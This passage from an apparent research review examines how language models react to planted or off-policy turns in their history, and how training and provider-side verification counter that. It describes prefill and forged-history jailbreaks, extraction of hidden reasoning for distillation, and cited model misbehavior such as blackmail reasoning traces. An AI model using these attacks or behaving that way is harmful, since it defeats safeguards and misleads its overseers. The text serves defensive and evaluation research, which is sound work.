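The immediate effects were more alike. In the blackmail scenario, the off-policy sentences changed the plan in the text right after them 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 67% for the resampled sentences. Many of those changes must have faded before the final decision, which fits the researchers' observation that models often ignored off-policy sentences or quickly overwrote them.

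Sentences that the same model had written in a different run did no better than handwritten ones, so a sentence must also fit the reasoning before it. However, the resampled sentences may have been more persuasive because they were more specific to the case, since the researchers matched them on general meaning and not on strength. The experiment also concerns reasoning within a single response, so its results may not apply to complete earlier turns.

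### When a mistake has also changed the world

When a model makes a mistake while using tools, it may also change something outside its history, for example by sending an email or entering a wrong value in a database. Deleting the mistake from the history does not undo those effects. A planted mistake usually changes only the history.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, varied an AI agent's record and its environment separately. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the environment, edited either the record or the environment, and had a model continue from there. The record includes receipts, which are messages from the environment giving the result of each action.

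Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They chose 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, and left that value in the grid throughout. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every point under four versions of the record. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries (usually three) that were right at the end.

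| Record shown to the model | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note that points out the mistake and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

Both the helpful note and the rewritten record contained the right value, but the note raised the score by 15.2 points compared with the neutral note, while the rewriting lowered it by 6.4 points compared with the unedited record. One explanation for the loss is that an agent that reads an entry as finished has little reason to return to it. That can't be the full explanation, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points were lost on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for that part.

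The two conditions also differ in several ways at once. The note came from the user, while the rewritten action came from the agent. The mistake stayed visible with the note but not with the rewritten action, and only the note said that work remained. Models may pay more attention to a correction from the user regardless of the state of the grid.

The second experiment directly changed the environment, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps and their database. When an agent first succeeded in changing the database, the researchers either kept or undid the change. In each case they showed a receipt reporting either success or failure, so some receipts were false. The table gives the share of whole tasks completed, over 1,040 runs by the same two models on 65 kinds of task.

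| Receipt | Change undone | Change kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

When the receipt was true, the models did about equally well whether the change had happened or not. A false receipt made them do worse in both directions. The effect of a success receipt, compared with a failure receipt, was

$$(48.8 - 38.5) - (28.5 - 45.4) \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

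more favorable when the change was really there (97.5% interval, 14 to 42). Across eight models from four companies, the same difference was clearly positive in six at that level of confidence.

On tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. However, the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was only the app's usual confirmation. This difference in explicitness may account for part of the 27 points.

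In experiments with inserted text, editing only the record can create a mismatch between the record and the environment, which can itself affect the results. Suppose a researcher compares an agent's faulty history with a cleaned-up version while the mistake remains in the environment. The mismatch puts the agent at a disadvantage in the cleaned-up version, so the comparison will understate how much the visible mistakes hurt the agent. In a follow-up on the same 319 grids, rewriting the record lowered performance by 5.5 points when the wrong value was still in the grid. When the researchers corrected the grid too, the drop was 1.6 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two drops was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5, so this evidence is weaker than the AppWorld result.

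Without interference, such mismatches are more common in some tasks than in others. In the runs that supplied the grids, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as entered. The researchers also checked 72 changes reported as successful in AppWorld, and all had taken effect.

The study doesn't test whether it matters if a model wrote the earlier work itself. Only GPT-5.5 in AppWorld continued its own work, while the other models continued another model's. GPT-5.5's 39-point difference can't be compared with Claude Sonnet 5's 15-point difference, because Claude completed so few of the tasks.

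Wang and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their misbehavior test by having each model write only one message. In a longer test, a model could look for the files it had supposedly copied and not find them, so the evaluator would need an environment in which the earlier actions had really happened.

### Controls that a sound experiment needs

The most basic control is to reload an untouched transcript that the model really wrote, using the same software, and ask the same question. This can rule out that the model disowns everything. Genuine transcripts of serious misbehavior are hard to get, but Macar and colleagues collected some for their study of blackmail. They gathered 20 reasoning traces from each of four models, all showing the model arriving at blackmail by itself. Researchers could ask those models whether they wrote the traces.

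If a model disowns planted text that agrees with it, disagreement can't be the reason. On a question of taste, researchers can test this by planting an argument for the option the model already prefers. For the misbehavior test, the nearest equivalent would be to have Gemini write harmless transcripts in the same way as the others. If Opus disowned those just as often, the likely cause of the denials would be Gemini's writing, and if Opus accepted them, the likely cause would be the misbehavior.

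If inserted text matches the model's own style, the model can't detect it by an unfamiliar voice. Opus mostly failed to notice insertions that imitated its genuine answers, but imitation can leave traces of its own. When Wang and colleagues replaced turns, several models were slightly more suspicious of paraphrases and of one model's imitations of another than of ordinary replacements. Resampling avoids these traces because the tested model writes the text in the right context and the researcher only selects it. But if one reply in a thousand has the required content, finding it takes about a thousand attempts, and resampling can't produce text that the model never writes.

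Researchers also need to remove formatting traces left by the software, such as hidden message tags, so that a model can't use them to recognize an insertion. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw request sent to the model.

As with Serval's ledger, an experiment that adds text needs neutral text of the same length for comparison. Pakhomov and colleagues' neutral note had no detectable effect on the grids. In a separate test on AppWorld, a similar note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points.

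Putting the same text in another role helps separate a reaction to the content from a reaction to the assistant label. Chen and colleagues did this with wrong claims in a model's reasoning, repeating them word for word in a user message, a tool response or a block of stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, the most effective of these three roles significantly raised the rate at which models openly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On math problems, Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the wrong claims in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% when they appeared as stored memory, 60% when they came from the user and 3% when they came from a tool.

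That comparison is flawed because the claim appeared only once in the baseline, so the increase could come partly from repeating it near the end of the conversation. In a further test on one model, Chen and colleagues found that setting the repeated claim apart with neutral brackets or tags accounted for part of the increase, and the role label accounted for the rest. A cleaner baseline would have included a second copy of the claim under the assistant label.

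Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately, so that readers don't take a change of course as proof that the model detected the insertion, or silence as proof that it didn't. On the questions about power-seeking and morality, resistance alone would have made Opus look very good at detecting planted text, when its detection was close to chance. The researchers also urge developers to measure both abilities before releasing a model. An evaluator with both measurements for every transcript can report the rate of misbehavior separately for transcripts the model accepts as its own and those it flags as planted.

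## Can training teach a model to discount turns it did not write?

Training can make a model much less likely to follow a bad start to a response that someone else wrote. But none of the methods tested so far clearly teaches a model to recognize that someone else wrote it. When researchers trained models to disown prefilled responses, most of the models became easier to steer with a prefill.

A model could discount a planted turn in three ways. It could recognize that the words are not its own, report this when asked, or resist the words when it decides what to do next. A model can do one of these without the others. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rejected a planted answer but still claimed to have written it. Training one of these abilities may therefore leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

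### Training recognition

Training a model to recognize its own text seems fairly easy. Lindsey cites earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models until they were very good at telling their own outputs from text by people and other models. The better the models recognized their own responses, the more strongly they preferred them. This could be an unwelcome side effect, since models already rate their own code too generously.

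It is also unclear whether better self-recognition improves behavior. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In nearly every case, the harmful fine-tuning had also reduced the models' ability to recognize their own text to about chance. Training them in self-recognition brought misalignment nearly back to its level before the harmful fine-tuning, but so did three comparison trainings, one of them on ordinary MMLU questions. The improvement therefore probably came from further training on harmless data, whatever its subject. The work concerns misalignment in general, so it doesn't show whether self-recognition training would help a model cope with a planted turn.

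### Training a model to report a prefill

Nguyen and colleagues trained nine of their ten models, all but Llama 3.3 70B, to say whether a response was intended or accidental. The correct answer was to claim an ordinary response and disown a prefilled one. For each request, the researchers sampled up to 16 answers from the model itself and used their classifier to mark the correct ones. They then tried three methods: imitation of the correct answers, preference training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. All three applied the training signal only to the answer about intent, not to the response before it.

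The models were trained on three benchmarks of harmful requests and tested on 584 requests from a fourth. The table shows the six models with at least 8 billion parameters. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the claim rates for ordinary and prefilled responses. Each range covers the three training methods. The last column uses the larger of two safety classifiers.

| Model | Gap, question about intent | Gap, question about tampering | Harmful answers after a prefill |
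|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7 → 63.0 to 67.0 | 12.7 → 0.0 to 5.3 | 62.5% → 64.2 to 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 → 29.1 to 57.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 61.3% → 65.8 to 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7 → 18.3 to 46.2 | 21.2 → 13.2 to 16.4 | 65.2% → 67.0 to 69.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9 → 63.0 to 70.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 63.0% → 66.3 to 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6 → 11.5 to 27.6 | −11.8 → −20.5 to −14.0 | 46.1% → 69.0 to 69.5% |
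| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 → 6.0 to 6.5 | 0.2 → −0.2 to 0.0 | 67.0% → 66.1 to 68.0% |

On the question about intent, the gap between claims to ordinary responses and claims to prefilled ones widened in all six models, though in the three smaller models the results depended on the method. The gap widened mainly because the models claimed more of their ordinary responses. Llama 3.1 8B claimed 40% of its ordinary responses before training and between 71% and 80% afterwards, while its claims to prefilled responses fell from 19% to between 4% and 16%. The clearest exceptions were the two larger Gemma models under preference training, whose claims to prefilled responses fell by about 19 points while their claims to ordinary ones rose by less.

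A wider gap may not mean better recognition, because a model could still have answered mostly correctly by claiming refusals as its own and disowning harmful text. To remove this shortcut, a training set would need harmless responses that were prefilled and harmful responses that the model wrote without a prefill.

The models' answers to the question about tampering suggest that they did learn something of this limited kind. If they had learned to recognize a prefill, they should have answered this question better too, but the gap shrank in the two models where it had been positive, grew more negative in Gemma 3 27B, and stayed near zero in the others.

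Under the larger classifier, harmful answers after a prefill became more common in all nine models under every method, except in Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning, where they fell by 0.9 points. Most increases were modest, but Gemma 3 27B's was about 23 points. Under the smaller classifier, they also became more common in most models but fell slightly in Llama 3.1 8B.

Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is that a model uses the same weights at every position in the text. To answer the question about intent, the model has to process the planted words, and it does so with the weights it would use to continue from them. Training that adjusts those weights for the later answer also changes the continuation, even though no part of the loss targets it. They add that these answers depend heavily on the model's refusal mechanism, so strengthening the answers may disturb refusal.

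This explains how the training could affect compliance, but not why it increased compliance so consistently. Some of the increase may be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, and Nguyen and colleagues compared their trained models only with untrained ones, so their results can't rule this out. Whatever the cause, the effect appeared mostly when the model was given a prefill. Without a prefill, the rate of harmful answers in the six larger models changed by less than five points.

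### Recovery examples

Most work on resistance descends from an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who had diagnosed safety training as only a few tokens deep. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$p_\theta(h \mid x) = p_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\; p_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Safety training can bring the whole product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. If the second factor is still close to 1, the model will complete the answer for anyone who supplies the first token.

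The remedy was to train on the second factor directly. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They showed the model the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal, using the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gave an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, and the resulting text was incoherent because the refusal interrupted the harmful answer at an arbitrary point. The researchers mixed in the model's own answers to harmless instructions to keep the rest of its behavior the same.

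Training reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token prefill. On a general test of answer quality, its win rate against an older model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training also helped when nobody had planted text in the model's answer. Sampling with unusual settings can produce harmful answers, because the model sometimes starts badly and then carries on. The recovery examples cut the success rate of this approach from 54.9% to 11.3% on one benchmark. The model had written these bad starts itself, so the improvement can't depend on recognizing text the model didn't write. But it might partly reflect fewer bad starts, since half of the examples were ordinary refusals.

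The recovery examples don't identify who wrote the harmful words, and the model never disowns those words in its refusals, so the method trains resistance but does not directly train recognition or reporting. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a related idea in which a model learns to produce a special reset token that discards the reply so far and starts again. A reset goes further than a late refusal, which leaves the harmful words in the reply.

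A model can also gain some resistance from training that isn't about prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method designed to defend against attacks in the prompt. Across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, it lowered the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%. The attacks still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on one of the five, Llama3-8B, and the paper concludes that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefills. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to internalize a safe role instead of imitating refusals. For most of the base models tested, a prefill increased harmful answers much less after this training than after ordinary fine-tuning.

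### Training on flawed reasoning

Reasoning models can be similarly swayed, toward safe or unsafe answers, by reasoning they did not write. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about a harmful request. When that reasoning came from the least safe model in the group, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of safe answers fell from 68% to 48%. When it came from the safest model, the smallest model's share rose from 14% to 51%.

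Peng and colleagues' training method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning on prompts that include a misleading start to the model's reasoning. This planted start is written by a model and leads toward complying if the request is harmful, or toward refusing if it is harmless. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that follows the planted reasoning scores poorly. The training signal covers only the tokens that come after the planted reasoning. Because the prompts include both kinds of request, the model can't earn a high reward just by refusing more.

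The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The first three rows for each model give the percentage of safe answers, and the fourth gives a helpfulness score on harmless questions that can sound dangerous.

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Llama 8B, with flawed reasoning planted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
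| Llama 8B, jailbreaks in the prompt | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Llama 8B, harmless questions | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 14B, harmful requests | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen 14B, with flawed reasoning planted | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Qwen 14B, jailbreaks in the prompt | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 14B, harmless questions | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

Ordinary training did almost as well as RECAP on plain harmful requests, but RECAP did better when the model had to recover from planted reasoning or resist a jailbreak. RECAP also remained effective when the researchers planted the entire reasoning section, leaving the model to write only its final answer, and when they planted the flawed start again after the model had recovered. After three rounds of this, 97.4% of answers were safe with RECAP, compared with 69.7% with ordinary training.

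Peng and colleagues got the best results when they planted unsafe reasoning in half of the training prompts. When every harmful request came with it, the model got too little practice at starting its own reasoning, and safety scores fell from their peak. Longer planted passages helped up to about 500 words, but 700 was too many. A model trained on safe planted reasoning did worse than one trained with none, because it could earn the reward by following the reasoning it was given.

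It did not matter much which model had produced the flawed reasoning. A Qwen3 model trained on flawed starts from a small Llama model scored almost the same as one trained on flawed starts from a Qwen model. Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses misleading starts for half of its training data, but it produces its test prefills the same way as its training starts, so its test is easier than Peng and colleagues'.

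### Consistency training

A different approach is to train a model to behave as if the inserted text were not there. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four ways of doing this. They measured success by the prefill attack rate, the additional compliance that a prefill causes:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, a_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x),$$

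where $a_{1:k}$ is the prefill. The subtraction matters because a model that complies with a request anyway has not been led by the prefill.

One method compares the model's outputs with and without the prefill. The other three compare its overall activations, its attention patterns, and the activations of its feed-forward layers, respectively. The researchers combined the feed-forward method with output matching because the feed-forward method damaged the model when used alone.

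| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| Matching overall activations | 50% | 80% |
| Matching attention patterns | 46% | 36% |
| Matching outputs | 0% | 0% |
| Matching outputs and feed-forward activations | 0% | 0% |

The internal methods failed because they compare the model's states on the tokens that both versions share, which are the prompt tokens. A token's state depends only on the text up to that token, and the prefill comes after the whole prompt, so the states are identical in both versions and there is nothing to correct. J-Anchor relies on the same fact when it takes its reference point from a token before the inserted text.

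Matching outputs works because it applies to the prefilled stretch itself. If $p_0$ is the original model and $D$ is the KL divergence, the main part of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} D\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t})\big).$$

At every point in the prefill, the model learns to predict the first word it would have written in its own reply. For a harmful request, that word usually begins a refusal. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tokens that open an assistant turn and got a similar effect without training.

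The two zeros come from 50 test prompts per model, so a true rate of a few percent could have been missed. Llama's general ability hardly changed, with an MMLU score of 59.4% before output matching and 58.6% after. But the training loss pulls the model back to the beginning of its reply whether the planted opening is good or bad, which is desirable only because the requests are harmful. A developer who prefills a harmless answer wants the model to continue from it, and Gautam and colleagues report prefill results only for harmful requests.

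Training against other problems also helped. On a different set of prompts, where the prefill attack rate for the untrained Gemma model was 52%, it fell to 34% after training against jailbreaks in the prompt, to 34% after training against flattery of the user's opinions, and to 40% after training the model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. None of that training involved prefills. (The comparison needs some caution, because the paper reports the same change, from 0.49 to 0.87, as more successful jailbreaks in one place and as more refusals in another.)

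### Wrong answers and agents' mistakes

Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning or preference training on questions with ordinary wrong answers already in the conversation. After three planted mistakes by the assistant, the models trained this way with reinforcement learning were 43% more accurate on average than models given the same training without planted mistakes. The gain was uneven, with Gemma 2 2B's average on social reasoning rising from 25% to 63% while Qwen3-4B did no better on logical reasoning (58.6% and 58.4%). The models also improved by 60% on average when the wrong answer came from the user.

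This training did not reliably help the models correct mistakes they made during a live series of attempts. Nam and colleagues argue that recovering from misleading text and correcting one's own mistakes are different skills. Their training restores the accuracy a model would have had without the misleading text, but a model that got a question wrong by itself may not be able to answer it.

The source of the correction also affects what the model learns. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt and learns to match a stronger teacher's prediction for each token. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes how, when the attempt contains an error, the teacher predicts the next token from the same faulty text, so its predictions may train the student to continue the error. In one experiment, the student's accuracy on new problems fell even as it matched the teacher more and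 more closely. RECAP avoids this problem by rewarding the final answer, and recovery examples avoid it by supplying the refusal.

Recent work on agents gives models practice at recovering from mistakes. *PivotOPD* (2026) tested this with 72 decisive mistakes in a text-based simulation of household tasks, replaying each mistake eight times and letting the agent continue. The untrained agent recovered in 8.3% of runs, and standard distillation raised this to 20.3%. Training the agent to avoid such mistakes raised it to 45.8%, and adding practice at recovery raised it to 72.7%. Every version started from the same recorded mistakes, so most versions were recovering from steps they had not taken.

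Other methods have taught models not to be led by a history that really is their own. *MiRL* (2026) starts reinforcement learning partway through runs in which the same model had misbehaved. Because the misbehavior also changed files and programs, *MiRL* reruns the recorded commands in a fresh environment and keeps a run only if every command gives exactly the same output as before. This prevents the mismatch between record and environment that Pakhomov and colleagues found to be harmful. *DeLoop* (2026) collects cases in which an agent repeated an earlier action and got the same result, and uses preference training to discourage such loops. In Qwen3-8B, this cut them from 57.3% to 6.1%.

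### "This is not mine" or "this is a bad start"

A model that has learned to resist planted text may have learned to discount words it did not write, or to correct a bad start regardless of who wrote it. In most of these experiments, the planted text was also bad, so either rule would have earned the reward. The two rules lead to different behavior only when the planted text is good or the model's own text is bad.

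| Start of the reply | If the rule is "this is not mine" | If the rule is "this is a bad start" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, written by someone else | Departs | Departs |
| Bad, written by the model | Continues | Departs |
| Good, written by someone else | Departs | Continues |
| Good, written by the model | Continues | Continues |

The limited evidence favors the rule about bad starts. Recovery examples helped against bad starts that the model had written itself. RECAP improved safety on jailbreaks with no planted reasoning, and Peng and colleagues found that their models revised their own unsafe or mistaken reasoning more often. Nam and colleagues' training worked on errors in the user's message, which a model would not mistake for its own text. Their models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters and may also have had little ability to tell which text they wrote, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found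 that models were more certain on their own text and that this effect grew with model size.

Still, a model could learn to use authorship, because authorship could act through a separate mechanism. Tsui compared activations at the end of the same error when it appeared in the assistant's turn and in the user's message. The average difference gave a direction for conversational role. Shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B along this direction, toward the user's side, generally made the models correct more errors in their own turns, while random directions usually had little effect. At the strongest setting, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting itself, as if it were replying to a user's message.

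Adding "Wait" after the error barely moved either model along that direction, yet it also led to many more corrections. So a model can correct an error by treating it as someone else's or by checking it again. Tsui expected training on examples full of corrections to strengthen both tendencies. The fine-tuning reduced the blind spot on math problems even though over 98% of its examples were about other subjects, which suggests a general habit of checking. But the direction reflects both the text's role and its position, so it may represent the start of a new turn as much as authorship.

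An experiment could separate the two rules by filling in the whole table. Researchers would train a model as usual on bad starts from other models and then test it on all four kinds of start, matched for topic, length and quality. The model's own starts would have to come from repeated sampling on the same prompts, because a start copied from another conversation may no longer fit. If $R$ is the rate at which the model departs from a start, the two effects are

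$$E_{\text{author}} = R(\text{good, other}) - R(\text{good, own}), \qquad E_{\text{quality}} = R(\text{bad, own}) - R(\text{good, own}).$$

An increase in $E_{\text{author}}$ after training would be evidence that the model learned to discount text it did not write, while $E_{\text{quality}}$ would increase if it learned to discount bad starts, and both could happen. Repeating the test with the same text in the user's message, as Tsui did, would show how much the result depends on labeling the text as the assistant's. The model should be large enough to have some signal of authorship to learn from. Researchers should also ask it, in several wordings, whether text was inserted, so that they measure its ability to report insertion separately.

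### The cost of too much distrust

A model that discounted everything it had not written would be less useful. Worked examples only help if the model follows replies that a developer invented, and when a conversation moves from one model to another, the second model has to accept what the first one said. The model would also sometimes reject its own good work, because no model can reliably identify its own words. Opus 4.6, for example, denied writing most of its successful programming transcripts.

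Even a mild warning can make a model depart from more of its own genuine answers. Wang and colleagues told Opus 4.5 not to second-guess every turn, yet with their warning it departed from 12% of its genuine earlier answers instead of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand contains a planted turn, a model with that 12% rate would depart from about 1,200 genuine answers in 10,000 conversations to resist at most ten planted ones.

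Off-policy text can also be better than what the model would have written. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trained models on hard problems by having them continue correct partial solutions that they were unlikely to write at that point. Most of these solutions came from earlier sampling with the same base model. Starting from them made success more likely, and the models also got better at solving the same problems from scratch. A model that discounted all off-policy text would lose this benefit. Some reasoning models already make too little use of good text. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three reasoning models correct solutions to competition math problems. The models often ignored the solutions, kept reasoning and reached a wrong answer.

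Training a model to recognize turns it did not write would also create a problem for safety researchers. A model that had learned to spot an attacker's insertions would probably spot an evaluator's too, which would make tests that plant a history of misbehavior harder to interpret.

Teaching a model to correct bad starts avoids most of these drawbacks, because the model can still use good text from any source. But this training protects the model only from text that looks bad. A statement in a planted turn that the model has already checked a file, or that the user has approved a payment, may not look wrong.

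## Should the surrounding system verify who wrote each turn?

The service that runs a model can verify which earlier turns the model wrote, while the model itself has to guess. The service can keep its own copy of each reply or add a signature that exposes any later change. Either method could catch a planted claim that the model had already checked a file, even if the claim looked plausible. Verification is worth having wherever an outsider could alter the history, although it can't show whether a genuine reply was right. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a check on conversation histories that protects Claude's hidden reasoning but leaves much of the visible conversation unverified.

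### Who keeps the history

Suppose a user asks for a joke, the model tells one about a penguin, and the user asks for another. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* uses a similar exchange to explain how a conversation continues from one request to the next.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer's software keeps the history. It sends the user's first request, the model's joke about a penguin and the user's second request together. If someone has changed the penguin to a giraffe, the service running the model has no other copy to check it against, and the model receives a giraffe joke under the assistant label. That hardly matters for a joke, but a false statement that the user had approved a payment would also go undetected.

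Alternatively, the provider can keep the history. The client sends only the request for another joke, with an identifier for the previous response, and the service looks up the penguin joke itself, so changing the client's copy doesn't affect what the model reads. OpenAI offers both arrangements. Its older Chat Completions interface leaves the history to the developer, while its newer Responses interface can link responses by identifier or use a stored conversation, as OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and stored conversations for longer. Developers who don't want OpenAI to hold their users' conversations can stop it from storing responses, but then they have to send the history themselves.

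In March 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* disclosed that forged conversation histories could get most leading AI systems to produce restricted content. Services that kept the conversation on their own servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, were not exposed. Most providers relied on the client's copy of the conversation, which is easier to run at scale. Microsoft counted a task as a success if any of up to five attempts worked, so the results show that the weakness was widespread but not how often a single attempt would succeed.

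The product provides this protection, not the model. ChatGPT users can't rewrite the stored replies, but developers who use OpenAI's models directly can supply their own assistant messages. A ChatGPT user can still quote an invented reply in a message, but the model receives it labeled as user text, and models tend to be more critical of mistakes in user text.

Storing a conversation doesn't by itself show who wrote each message. OpenAI lets developers start a stored conversation with items they supply, and its example is a user message, "Hello!" If a service accepts an invented assistant message in the same way, it will store that message just as it stores a real reply. To verify authorship, the service also has to record which messages its model generated.

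A third arrangement leaves the history with the client but adds a signature. The service computes a short code from the conversation and a secret key, and returns it with the joke:

$$s_t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(m_1, \dots, m_t).$$

Here $m_1, \dots, m_t$ are the messages up to and including the reply, $K$ is the key, and MAC stands for message authentication code. When the client sends the conversation back, the service recomputes the code and compares the two. The giraffe version gives a different code, and nobody without the key can work out the right one, so the service can reject the request without having stored the conversation.

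The code has to cover the earlier messages as well as the reply. Otherwise, someone could move an answer the model wrote into a different conversation, where it would be off-policy but still pass verification.

Encryption also hides the text from the client, so it works for reasoning that the provider wants to keep private but not for a joke that the user wants to read.

### Claude models without prefill

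Anthropic once advised developers that "A little prefilling goes a long way!", but since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a request that prefills the response has returned an error. The *Model Migration Guide* most often recommends that developers use a setting that controls the output format instead. Later models have the same restriction, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

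With this change, the service rejects the text because of its position at the end of the conversation, so it doesn't need to know who wrote it. Claude therefore always starts its own message, and an outsider can no longer use a prefill to get it past the point where it would usually refuse.

Complete earlier turns are still allowed, whoever wrote them. Agno, whose software connects developers to Claude through several cloud services, fixed the resulting errors by adding a user message whenever a conversation ended with an assistant message. The text that would have been a prefill now reaches Claude as a complete earlier turn. Claude can respond to it in a new turn, but the service still hasn't checked who wrote it.

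### What preserved thinking checks

Claude may reason before it answers, and the API that developers' software uses returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The client sends the block back with each later request so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. Under a system called preserved thinking, the API now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when each block was produced. If any of these have changed, the request fails. Anthropic explains that developers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks and let the request through.

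On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers all API accounts. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Older accounts can opt in to the error on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse from them.

The abuse is distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Encryption was supposed to keep Claude's reasoning private, but people could get Claude to reveal it by altering the conversation before a thinking block. Anthropic warns that a model trained on such material can gain some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. On four of the six models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This restriction also protects private information in the reasoning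 if someone shares or leaks a transcript.

Preventing distillation requires much less than verifying every reply. Suppose Claude has told two jokes, with some reasoning before each, and someone changes the first joke from one about a penguin to one about a giraffe before the user asks for a third. The first joke comes before the second thinking block, so that block fails the check and the request returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to drop such blocks. In that case the request succeeds, but Claude loses its reasoning about the second joke and reads the giraffe joke under the assistant label. The API response lists the dropped blocks, but the developer receives it only after Claude has answered.

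Even the stricter setting doesn't verify the whole visible conversation. The API compares each block with what came before it. Based on Anthropic's description, a change to the newest joke would seem to pass, because that joke comes after its own reasoning. Anthropic also lets developers add a turn from another company's model as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier thinking stays valid. In a sample response from Anthropic, the thinking block has a signature but the visible text does not.

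A valid block therefore shows that the earlier messages are the same ones Claude read when it produced the block, but not that Claude wrote them. A conversation that opens with a developer's invented examples will pass as long as the developer doesn't change them. A missing block is poor evidence of tampering, because the API also drops blocks when a conversation moves to a model or account that can't read them.

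### Rules for unverified replies

A company can also limit the harm from planted turns by training its models to give them little weight. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its own fundamental rules come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by defaults that context can override. Assistant messages rank below all of them, under "No Authority", along with tool outputs and quoted text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this ranking in their summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

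Under this rule, a planted reply in which the assistant promises to answer only in rhyme does not oblige the model to rhyme. A genuine promise has no authority either, so the model doesn't need to work out who made it. The OpenAI document adds that the assistant's previous messages should not influence how it interprets higher-level principles. If models followed this perfectly, planted replies that comply with earlier requests would not make them less likely to refuse later ones. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

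The rule also covers only instructions. A wrong running total is not an instruction, but it can still make the next answer worse. A model also can't ignore its earlier replies, because it needs to know, for example, which joke it told in order to tell a different one.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should think and behave, names three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results, tool outputs, and replies from other instances of Claude that did part of a task as information, not as commands. The constitution notes that operators "could inject text into the conversation", but its account of these roles doesn't specify how much weight Claude should give its own earlier messages.

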